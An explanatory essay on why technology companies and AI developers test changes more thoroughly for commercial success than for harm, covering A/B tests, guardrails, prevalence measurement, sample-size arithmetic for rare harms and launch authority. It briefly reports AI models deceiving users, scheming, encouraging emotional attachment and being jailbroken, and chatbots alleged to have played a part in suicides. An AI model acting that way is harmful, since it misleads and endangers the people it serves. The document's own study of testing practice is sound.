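# Why technology companies test products more thoroughly for commercial success than for harm

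## Product tests and safety tests

Technology companies use product tests to find out whether a change serves a commercial goal, such as more use, better user retention or higher revenue. They use safety tests to find out whether a product, or a change to it, causes or enables harm to users or anyone else. Online platforms, such as social networks, search engines and streaming services, run enormous numbers of product tests. Most are A/B tests, experiments that give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. Safety tests are more varied, ranging from staff trying to break a product before its release to daily estimates of how much hateful material users saw. Companies usually run safety tests on fewer changes and give the results less weight when deciding what to release.

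### One change, from idea to release

Suppose a video app has 100 million users, and one of its engineers wants to change a setting in the recommender, the software that picks which video plays next. The change would raise the share of videos from accounts the user has never watched from one in ten to one in five. The engineer thinks this will make people watch longer.

To find out, the company picks two million users at random, gives half of them the new setting (the treatment group) and leaves the other half on the old one (the control group). Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike in age, habits and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If the treatment group then watches noticeably more, the setting is the likely cause. Drug trials use the same logic.

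In practice the company would start with far fewer people. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that begin with a small percentage of users, recalculate the results about every 15 minutes, and automatically shut an experiment down if certain metrics fall too far. If several hours pass without trouble, the software automatically includes more users.

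Before the test starts, the team chooses a main metric, the number it hopes to improve, which here is minutes watched per user per day. It also chooses guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. Here these are the share of users whose app crashes, the share who come back the following week, and user reports of harmful videos per thousand views.

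Two weeks later the treatment group has watched 0.6% more, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 0.9%. The interval is a range of true effects compatible with the data. If the company computed intervals this way for every experiment, about 95 in 100 would contain the true effect. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows why the width matters by comparing two gains of 4.5%, one with an interval from 4.1% to 4.9% and the other from 0.1% to 9.0%. Both are statistically significant, but with the wider interval the true gain could be almost nothing.

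The guardrail metrics look fine at first. Crashes and weekly returns have hardly changed. Reports of harmful videos are up 3%, with an interval of −5% to +11%. Because the interval includes zero, the results page shows "no significant change", and the product manager approves the launch.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a stricter rule used at Spotify. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and no metric may significantly worsen. Every guardrail must also pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the metric has not worsened by more than a tolerance the team fixed in advance. Finally, the experiment must pass validity checks, such as whether the two groups were the planned sizes. Under this rule, the invented setting would fail unless the team had agreed in advance to accept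 a rise of about 11% in harmful-video reports.

After the launch, the company keeps a small group of users, called the holdout, on the old setting to check whether the gain lasts. *KuaFu* (2026) describes the release of a new way to summarise users' past behaviour for a recommender. Engineers raised its share of traffic from 1% to 5%, 20%, 80% and 100% over four weeks, then kept 5% on the old version for ten more months. The value of goods sold rose 1.37% relative to that holdout, with an interval from 0.71% to 2.03%. Netflix uses a similar method to measure many changes at once. It periodically withholds improvements from a small fraction of members to measure its long-term progress on personalization, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

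### How routine the experiments are

Kohavi and colleagues reported that by 2020 Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running more than 20,000 such experiments a year, though the companies counted them differently. The software computed over 1,000 metrics for each experiment, and a user was typically in tens of experiments at once. The companies adopted a policy of testing everything because their own judgement had proved poor. About two-thirds of the promising ideas they built failed to improve the intended metric, and in well-tuned products such as search engines 80–90% failed. By contrast, a small change to ad titles on Bing that staff had rated a low priority turned out to be worth more than $100 million a year.

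The numbers have since grown. Drawing on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. They also cite Meta's own count of "hundreds of thousands". Lees and Martin Montull (2025) count thousands of experiments running at the same time in Meta's advertising system alone. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in a year, and that only about 12% of tests produced a win in the parts of the company that run most of them. AI companies have adopted the method too. OpenAI bought Statsig, which sells experimentation software, and Spotify's *A/B Test Bandwidth* takes the purchase as a sign that testing capacity has become the scarce resource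 now that AI has made software cheap to write.

Companies reject many of the changes they test. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes the rollbacks to guardrail metrics. The 42% figure needs some care because Spotify sells the testing platform, and elsewhere in the post the figure also counts changes that merely failed to improve their target. Still, a bad result can clearly stop a release at Spotify. Every experiment there must monitor guardrails "like app stability and core engagement". Engagement means user activity that a platform can count, such as clicks, time spent and return visits.

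### The main kinds of safety test

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a product fail. Before the video app changes its recommender, staff or hired outsiders might open an account as a 13-year-old, linger on a few sad videos, and see whether the app starts to show material about self-harm. If it does, the company learns that the failure is possible and how to reproduce it, but not how often it happens to real 13-year-olds. If the red team finds nothing, it may have tried the wrong things.

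A risk assessment before release, by comparison, is a forecast made before anything has been measured. Staff list the ways a change could hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide on precautions. If they do this honestly, the company learns what to look for early enough to alter the design. But the list will omit any harm that none of them thought of.

Prevalence measurement is the closest that safety testing comes to the routine statistics of product testing. Prevalence is the share of views or items that contain a given kind of harmful content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates it. Every day the system draws a random sample of the items that users saw, favouring those that have many views or look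 risky to an automatic classifier. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) labels each item against the written policy. The estimate corrects for the uneven sampling and weights each item by its views, so a forbidden picture seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once. Human reviewers used to do the labelling, which was so slow and costly that Pinterest measured prevalence infrequently.

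Facebook has used the same measure for years. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) calls it the company's most important metric because it captures the violating content that the company missed and people saw. It excludes borderline content, which is potentially harmful but breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules. The measure also does not show whether viewers came to harm. For violations that few people see, Meta can give only an upper limit on prevalence. A rise in the platform-wide figure does not show which of the week's many product changes caused it, unless Meta also measures prevalence within its experiments.

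In a survey of bad experiences, a company asks a sample of users whether, say, anyone sent them unwanted sexual messages in the past week. The answers can reveal harm that breaks no written rule or that nobody reported. Counts of user reports are a poor substitute because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, people under-report many harms and some do not report content they went looking for. But people forget, many decline to answer, and the surveys miss both users who left because of a bad experience and people outside the platform, such as the target of a rumour that spread on it.

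Developers of AI models run safety evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks scored by how often the model does something dangerous, such as giving usable help with a weapon or deceiving the person it works for. Developers can repeat these on each new version, which makes versions easy to compare. But the evaluations only measure behaviour on the chosen tasks, and a set of single prompts contains almost no information about how the model will affect a lonely user over three months of daily conversation.

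### Four dimensions of the gap

"Tests more thoroughly" can mean several things, and a company may do well on one and badly on another.

**Coverage** is the share of changes that get a test at all. Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at any time, and Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* that it cost too much to have a language model label the content each group saw in every experiment. Only a small subset of experiments got a measurement, and only one per group. Since January 2026 a cheaper method has covered about 100 experiments a day. A classifier scores every item, a daily labelled sample shows what fraction of items at each score level truly belong to a category, and the system applies those fractions to the content each group saw. This raised coverage more than twentyfold for the same labelling budget, with some loss of accuracy.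 In tests of two content filters, full labelling measured falls in exposure of about 19% and 24%, while the cheaper method measured 27% and 36%.

**Precision** is how small an effect a test can detect. Kohavi and colleagues note that a company with billions in revenue from one search page would lose tens of millions of dollars if it missed a true 0.5% fall in that revenue, so experiments commonly include over a million users. The invented video app measured watch time to within 0.3%, but harmful-video reports only to within 8%.

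The label "no significant change" hides this difference. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, all at Meta, criticise the common rule that a change is safe to launch if the confidence interval includes zero. They are concerned with technical changes that should leave the company's metrics where they were, but the argument carries over. The less data there is, the wider the interval, and the easier it is to pass. They would compute an expected loss instead, meaning the chance that the change makes things worse times the average damage if it does:

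expected loss = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here m is the estimated effect, with improvements counted as positive, and s is its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. The symbols φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. Harm reports on the video app rose by an estimated 3%, so m is −3%. With s at about 4.1%, the expected loss is about 3.5%. If the company had measured the same rise more precisely, with an interval from 1% to 5%, the expected loss would have been 3.0%. Yet the common rule stops only the more precise result, even though its expected loss is smaller.

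**Duration** is how long the company follows the effects. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Companies care about business results over quarters and years, so even for their own purposes they have to extrapolate. This mostly works for commercial metrics. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The workshop participants named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. When Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones, time spent fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the control group. These comparisons tracked use and revenue, so they don't show whether two weeks of data would reveal slow harms equally well, such as a habit that makes a teenager lose sleep.

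**Authority** is whether a bad result stops the release. If it does, the test is launch-blocking. Authority comes in degrees. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender in which severe deterioration in a guardrail blocks a change, moderate deterioration sends it to a person for review, and some metrics are only monitored. Alcain and colleagues likewise propose one threshold for blocking and a lower one for review. A company could carefully measure the prevalence of hate speech every day and still not make any launch depend on the result.

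### Neighbouring activities and hard cases

Content moderation consists of decisions about particular posts and accounts. Companies check the quality of these decisions too, and Meta publishes a "precision" figure for the accuracy of its enforcement (a different sense of the word from the one above). But moderators could judge every post correctly under the rules while a new recommender setting doubled the audience for borderline videos, so a safety test would have to examine the setting itself.

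Security testing looks for ways an attacker could break in, steal data or take over a system. The term "red-teaming" comes from security testing, which overlaps with safety testing where an intruder could hurt users. But a secure product can still harm people who use it as intended. Legal compliance means that the product meets the law's requirements. Many harms are lawful, and some legal duties, such as filing accounts on time, have nothing to do with harm to users.

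The word "safety" can mislead because it sometimes refers to reliability. One of the Meta engineers behind the advertising figures above spent two years on what USENIX's *Experimenting with AI-Driven Systems* calls "Experiment Safety", which in that talk means stopping experiments from breaking the advertising system.

Crash rates are harder to classify. Spotify's engineers give the share of users with a crash as an example of a metric that should not get worse. For a music app this is mainly a product test, because listeners leave an app that keeps crashing. In an app that warns diabetics of low blood sugar, the same metric is both a safety test and a product test. A test counts as a safety test if its result bears on harm and as a product test if its result bears on a commercial goal, and it is often both. Tracking crash rates is therefore weak evidence that a company takes harm seriously,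 since it would track them for commercial reasons anyway.

Whether a spam filter helps or hurts the business can also depend on how long the test runs. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, and the filters against clickbait and against pages built only to carry ads mattered most. Sigerson and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In a one-month product test, the filters would have looked bad for the business and justified only by the protection they gave users, but over two years they helped the business as well as users.

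## How large the gap is, and where it does not appear

Measuring the gap directly would require a list of every change a company released in a year, the tests each one went through, and whether any result stopped or altered the release. No large platform or AI developer publishes such a list. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and company reports, all of which are skewed. Employees leak memos about warnings that managers ignored, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for the same thing, but hardly anyone leaks the file on a launch that went well. A leaked memo can therefore prove that something happened without showing how often. Company reports are skewed the other way because companies choose which figures to publish, and even an accurate figure may be the most flattering one available.

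One exchange in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) illustrates both problems. An MP cited an internal Meta document, reported by the BBC, which said that the financial incentives created by Meta's algorithms did not seem to fit the company's mission. Rebecca Stimson, Meta's UK policy director, replied that the documents were several years out of date and that Meta had since changed the algorithms, but she gave no measurement of the effect. The best evidence is therefore what companies admit against their own interest, and facts that both they and their critics accept.

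### Coverage

The clearest count of this gap covers AI developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists which benchmarks the developers of seven well-known models reported. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can run on a model. One table covers nine benchmarks of capability, such as hard science questions and software repair. The other covers nine for safety and related qualities, such as bias, refusal of harmful requests, and whether the model can talk someone into handing over money. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results in the capability table and 5 of 63 in the other. Google's Gemini 3 had eight capability results and no safety results.

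This count probably overstates the difference in testing. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely publish the results on shared benchmarks. The capability table consists largely of industry-standard tests, so it was bound to look fuller. The models date from 2025, and one of the nine "responsible AI" benchmarks measures factual accuracy, which only sometimes bears on harm. So the count shows that buyers can compare models on capability much more easily than on safety. Independent evaluators show the same imbalance, as their public rankings mostly cover reasoning, coding and mathematics. Stanford HAI attributes this partly to the difficulty of finding measures that work across different uses, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis.

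The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine answered, and seven outside experts graded the results. For risk assessment, which covers how companies test their flagship models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each got an F. The institute says it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so an F may partly reflect secrecy. The index grades safety testing but not product testing, so it doesn't measure the gap between them.

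Among platforms, Meta provides the most figures to compare. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Meta counts its experiments in the hundreds of thousands, as the previous section noted. Dividing one figure by the other would be wrong, because a single review may cover a feature that goes through fifty experiments, and many experiments adjust things that could hardly hurt anyone. More importantly, a review only forecasts harm, so a change can pass review and then go through an A/B test that measures a thousand effects on use but doesn't measure harm.

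The plainest admission came from X's representative, Wifredo Fernández, who told the committee that X does not test its recommender for political bias and that he knew of no plan to start. MPs cited outside work, including a Sky News experiment using accounts with different political leanings, and said it showed X pushing right-wing content even to neutral users. Fernández objected that the Sky study had no control period. That may be a fair criticism, but X could fix the problem far more easily than Sky by running an A/B test on the recommender and counting what each group saw. X publishes the recommender's code, which lets outsiders study how it works but not run that experiment. People disagree about whether political bias is a harm at all, so the admission is evidence about one contested category, not about X's safety testing in general.

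### Precision

The best way to measure some dangers of an AI model is a human uplift trial, which is very similar to an A/B test. Researchers give one group of people access to the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. This gives an estimate, with a confidence interval, of how much the model adds. Exam questions about viruses can't provide that estimate, because a model may answer them correctly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed, though some may have done so on other models.

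Safety scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The ordinary-use ratings are informative, but a developer that publishes only those has not shown how its model behaves with the users most likely to misuse it.

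Platforms sometimes cannot say even whether a harm has increased or decreased. The committee's chair asked Google, Meta, TikTok and X whether they carried more misinformation than a year earlier, and none gave a figure. In a follow-up letter, TikTok reported removing about 2.8 million misinformation videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year before. That could mean misinformation doubled, TikTok got better at finding it, or some of both. Other figures in the letter are more encouraging. The share of published videos that broke any of the rules fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, and the share of removed videos that were taken down before anyone had watched them rose from 80% to 93%. But TikTok would have needed the prevalence of misinformation to answer the chair's question.

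### Duration

There is little evidence on how long companies measure harm compared with commercial success. Harm is sometimes measured for longer. Meta began publishing the prevalence of hate speech years ago and TikTok reports its content removals every quarter, whereas a typical A/B test ends within three months. But the Meta and TikTok figures cover the whole platform, so it would be almost impossible to find in them a harm that developed slowly because of one new feature.

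Stanford HAI describes two attempts to study chatbot companionship, where harm might take months to develop. INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts, tests whether a model encourages emotional attachment or keeps some distance. The four models tested encouraged attachment more often. Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined over 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion app, and found harms ranging from verbal abuse to encouragement of self-harm. Neither study followed a sample of users over time. The Replika study also can't give a rate of harm, because people who post their conversations online are unlikely to be typical users. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks don't cover harms arising from a continuing relationship, so many developers may not be looking for them.

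### Authority

The fullest public account of who can stop a launch concerns Meta. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a new review process. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review the project if it involves new risks or the team asks them to. Under the plans in the documents, Meta would automate up to 90% of risk assessments, and it was considering automating those for AI safety, risks to young users, violent content and falsehoods.

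Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* reported, citing the news site The Information, that privacy teams might lose their say in delaying launches.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept people for "novel and complex issues", and audited the system's decisions. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said staff write rules in advance, for example about deleting data, and the system applies them so that nobody has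 to remember to. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that Meta cut staff from its risk team in October 2025 but kept human review for high or novel risks. By March 2026, Protti said AI did a first pass in most cases and experts checked its accuracy.

Both sides accept the outline of the procedure and mostly disagree about how to describe it. Automation could well improve coverage, because software applies a written rule as consistently to the ten-thousandth proposal as to the first. Meta (2026) told investors that AI was speeding up product development and would make new apps much easier to release, which will mean more to review. In the cases it automates, Meta no longer requires approval from someone outside the product team before launch. It is unknown whether more harmful changes got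 through as a result, because neither NPR's documents nor Meta's replies include any figures on outcomes. The change may have mattered less in the European Union, where Meta said that decisions about products would stay with its Irish headquarters.

As of June 2026, it was often unclear who at AI developers had the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives, and they found no procedure at xAI linking a breached safety threshold to a deployment decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside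 the company, which was too late to block that use.

Executives can overrule a safety team, but they can also launch a product that did badly in an A/B test, so the power to override doesn't by itself show that companies take safety tests less seriously. Comparing how often executives override each kind of test would settle the question, but the published frameworks don't include those figures.

### The companies' case

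The companies report very large safety efforts. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since the 2016 US election and had 40,000 people working in those areas (Wagner, 2021, *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*). In 2024 Meta's website still gave a figure of over 40,000. TikTok spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety* (2025), and says it has thousands of trust and safety professionals in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026).

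The companies told Parliament about many measures that users can see. TikTok has about 50 preset protections for users under 16, who start with private accounts and cannot use direct messages. Meta places everyone under 18 in a restricted teen account by default. Google has doctors on staff who help test its AI answers to health questions, and it applies stricter quality standards to searches that could affect someone's health or finances. All four companies are subject to the UK's Online Safety Act. Those that discussed commercial incentives insisted that harm is bad for business because users and advertisers dislike it.

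TikTok also gave an example of the testing that critics say is missing, a product-style test with safety as the main outcome. Its representative, Alistair Law, said that before changing its safety operations the company tests whether the change makes moderation faster and more effective, and that it had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the UK regulator. He was defending job cuts at the time, and the committee did not see the results.

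Among AI developers, the gap is smallest for catastrophic misuse. The leading companies release their models with long system cards, which describe the models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme or can do AI research unaided, and the breadth of OpenAI's testing. They were less impressed by which dangers the companies chose to test for. One reviewer called the definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and disconnected from risks that include death. By then, families had sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots had played a part in suicides.

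Some of the figures companies give when asked about safety measure something else. When asked whether Meta's platforms were safe for children, Stimson said that 97% of parents and children had stayed with the teen settings. This measures retention, and people tend to keep default settings whether or not they work. The National Education Union had set up five Instagram accounts posing as 13-year-olds and used them for half an hour a day for a week. An MP who had seen the recordings said they contained violent, misogynistic and self-harm material. Stimson replied that test accounts may not behave like normal users, which is true, and five accounts are far too few to estimate what most teenagers see. Meta could find out by sampling what it shows to real teen accounts, as Pinterest does with its own users.

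Spending totals have a similar weakness. Facebook's 40,000 workers included outside contractors who moderated content. If the imaginary video app in the previous section hired a thousand moderators, they might remove more bad videos from both groups in the experiment. That is worth doing, but it would not show whether the new recommender setting had raised reports of harmful videos. A budget also doesn't show how many launches were measured for harm, how small an effect each measurement could detect, or how many launches the company delayed or cancelled because of the results.

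### Where testing for harm is strong

Some businesses test for harm as closely as for revenue, often because the harm costs them money. Under US law, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges, so banks and merchants bear nearly all of the cost. Card companies therefore score purchases for signs of fraud before approving them. They can test a new fraud filter much like any other product change, because they can put a dollar value on both the fraud it stops and the honest customers it turns away.

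People who are tricked into sending money themselves usually have much less protection than victims of card fraud. Americans lost $2.1 billion to social media scams in 2025, about eight times as much as in 2020, and Fortune reported that scams on Facebook alone cost users more than text and email scams combined. Users bore those losses, and platforms don't have to pay for the scams they miss the way banks pay for card fraud. This doesn't prove that platforms test less for scams than banks do for card fraud.

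In cybersecurity, the gap depends partly on who is harmed. An attack that shuts down a company's systems immediately loses the company business, and firms pay both staff and outsiders to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. When thieves copy customer records, customers suffer much of the damage, so the firm has less reason to spend on prevention. Several AI developers have adopted the field's bug bounties, paying outsiders who find ways to make a model behave dangerously.

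The law requires drug and aircraft makers to show that a new product is safe before they launch it, however well they expect it to sell. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the Food and Drug Administration evidence from controlled trials that it is safe and effective. An airliner needs certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. These approvals take years, however, and a platform that tests thousands of changes at once could not put each of them through anything similar.

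A legal requirement does not guarantee a good test either. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it did not give the FAA the simulator result. It also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft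 if pilots needed simulator training.

The comparison can't establish that technology companies would test for harm just as well if they bore the losses or needed approval first, because harms in these other industries are also unusually easy to recognise. A fraudulent charge has a date, an amount and a customer who complains about it, and an airliner crash is obvious. There is no such record when a teenager sleeps badly after months of watching late-night videos, and even a company that wanted to know whether its recommender was the cause would have trouble finding out.

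## Why harm is harder to measure than engagement

Even if the managers of the imaginary video app sincerely wanted to know whether the new recommender setting hurts anyone, and would pay whatever a good test costs, they would learn much less about harm than about watch time. Much of this difference comes from arithmetic, not from any incentive to ignore harm.

### How many users a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Companies commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level, which means that a change with no effect would still produce a false alarm one time in 20. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule of thumb for the number of users this takes:

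n = 16 × variance / (effect)²

Here n is the number of users in each group. The effect is the smallest difference between the two averages that the company wants to detect, in the same units as the metric. The variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how much users differ from one another. The 16 comes from the two error rates. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and for 80% of results to be significant, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total. Squaring 2.8 and then doubling the result, because both averages contain chance error, gives about 16.

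Users of the video app watch for an average of 30 minutes a day. The standard deviation is 40 minutes because many people watch very little and a few watch for hours. A 0.5% change is 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds. The variance is 1,600, so the test needs 16 × 1,600 / 0.15², or about 1.1 million users per group. An app with 100 million users has more than enough.

Now suppose that a serious harm, such as an injury that puts someone in hospital, happens to one user in 100,000 during the test period. When an outcome either happens or doesn't, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users it happens to. For a rare outcome this is almost exactly p, or 0.00001 here. A 10% rise would be one extra case per million users, so the test needs 16 × 0.00001 / 0.000001², or 160 million users per group. The app has only 100 million users, and even a test that included all of them could reliably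 detect only a rise of nearly 20% or more. In the test with 1.1 million users per group, there would be about 11 cases in the control group and 12 in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet if the company launched the change to everyone, the same 10% rise would mean 100 more serious injuries in each period as long as the test.

For rare outcomes, the formula simplifies to n = 16 / (p × r²), where r is the relative change. To detect a 10% rise, a company needs about 1,600 cases in each group, however rare the harm is. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many users, and an effect half the size requires four times as many. To detect a 0.5% rise in the app's serious injuries, as it can for watch time, the company would need 64 billion people per group, about eight times the world's population.

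All this assumes that the company sees every case, but it has no access to hospital records and has to infer harm from what people type and watch. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs are common enough to study in an ordinary experiment. Detecting a 10% rise in the suicide signs would take about 1.1 million users per group, the same number as for watch time.

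But software has to find those signs, and it makes mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in trouble, and a detector catches 99% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 99 people in trouble and almost 10,000 who were fine. If true cases rose by 10%, the number of flags would rise by only 0.1%. To detect that change, the company would need more than 1.6 billion users per group, compared with 16 million if the detector were perfect.

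### Counting something more common

When a harm is rare, the usual solution is to measure a precursor that happens more often and tends to come before it. If one user in 100 sees a video that encourages self-harm, a company needs only about 160,000 users per group to detect a 10% rise in that share. Facebook planned to use this approach for violence in unstable countries, where riots would be too rare to compare directly between groups. Its internal *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* was designed to find which changes to ranking did most to reduce inflammatory posts. It was to run for a month in most of the countries that Facebook rated most at risk, excluding the United States, with 3% of users spread across three test conditions and 1% in a control group.

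This works only if the precursor captures how the change leads to the harm. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a methods paper on estimating long-term effects from short experiments, sets out two assumptions behind the standard approach. Surrogacy means that once you know a user's short-term measurements, knowing which group the user was in doesn't help you predict the long-term outcome. Comparability means that the short-term measurements predict the outcome in the new experiment the same way they did in the older data. If a limit on public resharing pushed rumours into private group chats, inflammatory posts would fall, but violence might not. The paper also points out that many changes keep affecting users after the short test ends, so the early measurements may miss part of the effect.

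Commercial precursors can also stop predicting the outcomes they stand in for. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues noted that engagement at 7 days may predict engagement at 60 days until a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. The workshop concluded that a company cannot validate a short-term substitute without running at least some long experiments. A company can do that for retention, because it can see whether each user comes back. To check that a precursor predicts suicide or ethnic violence, it would need the enormous samples it was using the precursor to avoid.

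Surveying both groups also lets the company measure a more common outcome instead of a rare one. If 5% of users report a bad experience in the past week, the company needs about 30,000 answers per group to detect a 10% rise, to 5.5%. If one in 50 people answers, it has to send 1.5 million invitations per group, which is feasible for a large platform but not for every experiment. The comparison also becomes unreliable if the new version changes who answers, for example by driving away the people it upset.

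Companies can also create the rare situation artificially. Because real conversations about suicide are a tiny share of traffic, OpenAI also tests models on more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult. Its updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of the suicide and self-harm cases, up from 77% for the previous version, a difference far too large to be chance. The company warns that error rates on such hard cases don't represent ordinary use. The test also measures the model's replies, which doesn't by itself show that fewer people came to harm.

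Simulated accounts serve the same purpose for a recommender. The video app could run a thousand accounts scripted to behave like unhappy 14-year-olds on the old setting and another thousand on the new one. Since the scripts are identical, any large difference in the videos recommended to the accounts almost certainly comes from the setting. But like red-teaming, this wouldn't show how often real teenagers see the same videos or how watching them affects a person.

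### Harm that appears after the test

A student who starts watching videos until 2 a.m. during a two-week product test may not fail an exam until three months after the test ends. Even commercial effects can take longer to develop than a typical experiment lasts. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. Academic studies of chatbots are often short too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier studies, including a three-week study made up of seven five-minute chats and a 12-week study with 28 new users of the companion app Replika. OpenAI has described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs may be spread across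 many ordinary-looking messages.

Google solved a version of this problem for advertising more than a decade ago. People who keep seeing bad ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers called ads blindness, and people who see useful ones become more willing to click. A short test of showing more ads would therefore measure the extra revenue but miss most of the blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer didn't work. The learned effect was small compared with the immediate effect of showing more ads, and the immediate effect changed with the seasons and with other updates to the system.

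The researchers solved this by showing both groups the same ads after the treatment ended, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned. They had to wait until the end for this result, usually about three months, so they added a second comparison that they could follow daily. Each day they took a new random sample of users who normally had the old version and gave them the new one for that day only. They then compared this sample with users who had used the new version for weeks. Since both groups were seeing the same version, the difference between them showed how much the long-term users had learned so far.

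The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) suggests using the method for other kinds of learned behaviour. A company could in principle use it to find out whether three months of late-night notifications left teenagers sleeping worse even after the notifications stopped.

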